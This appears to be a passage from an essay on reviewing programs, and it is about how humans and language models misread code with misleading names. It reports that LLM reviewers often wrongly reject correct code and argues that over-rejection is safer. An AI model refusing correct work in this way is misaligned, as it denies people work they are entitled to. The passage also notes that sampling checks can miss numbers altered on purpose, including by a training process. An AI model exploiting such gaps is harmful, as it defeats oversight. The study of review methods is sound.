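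Human reviewers may not read the code at all. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, including reviews by AI systems. One AI reviewer found an apparent error in a paper's code that, if real, would make the paper's core data wrong. The scientist who assessed this finding commented that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out."

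### Names, length and tables of numbers

A reader who opens the code will rely heavily on its names. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), misleading but plausible names led people to make quick mistakes that took them much longer to notice and correct. "Regularisation" is such a name when it labels a term that raises the score. Deleting every name isn't a good solution, because accurate names help people understand a program.

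Language models have a similar weakness. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that misleading names disrupt models' reading of code even when the code's structure stays the same. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) also finds that models are sensitive to names, but cautions that its tests don't show how often this causes failures in real projects. An automatic reviewer can at least read a program twice, once with the original names and once with neutral ones, and compare its conclusions.

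Length had no significant effect in the flag game, but the rules there contained between 17 and 49 symbols, a narrow range compared with the programs in earlier sections. Suppose a reader has a 99.9 percent chance of understanding each line correctly, and mistakes on different lines are independent. The reader would get through 100 lines without a mistake 90 percent of the time, but through 4,000 lines, about the length of the model of *Montezuma's Revenge*, less than 2 percent of the time. This calculation leaves out misunderstandings about how the lines work together.

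Size alone makes large tables of fitted numbers hard to check. Reading the 1.6 million entries in the handwriting program's table of pen movements would take more than 18 days at one per second without a break.

A reviewer could check a random sample instead. A sample of 300 would include at least one wrong entry 95 percent of the time if 1 percent of the entries were wrong, but only about once in 5,000 tries if a single entry were wrong. Sampling can therefore find widespread errors, but it would probably miss a few numbers that someone, or a training process, has changed for a purpose.

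### Help for readers

Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, so that people can't just approve everything. They also suggest showing examples of what a specification allows. Probabilistic programs suit the second idea because they can generate data. A reader of the fair-coin program could look at 20 simulated sets of ten tosses and notice that hardly any contain nine heads.

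Language models can also act as reviewers, but they may wrongly reject work rather than wrongly approve it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that they often reject correct code, and that asking them to explain their decisions or propose repairs can make this worse. A reviewer that rejects too much is safer than one that approves too much, but people may start to ignore its warnings.

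In *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026), one language model translates a formal statement into plain English without being told what its author meant, so it can't just repeat the author's intention. Another model then compares the translation with the original requirement. Given the coin program with its labels removed, the first model should describe one line as adding a bonus for every value of `p`, and a reader could compare that description with the label "regularisation."

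Amster's benchmark of 3,234 examples pairs requirements with program specifications and mathematical theorems. In each example, someone had already written down what the formal statement should mean. A newly discovered theory has no such requirement, so translating it can show what it claims, but people still need data to find out whether the claim is true.
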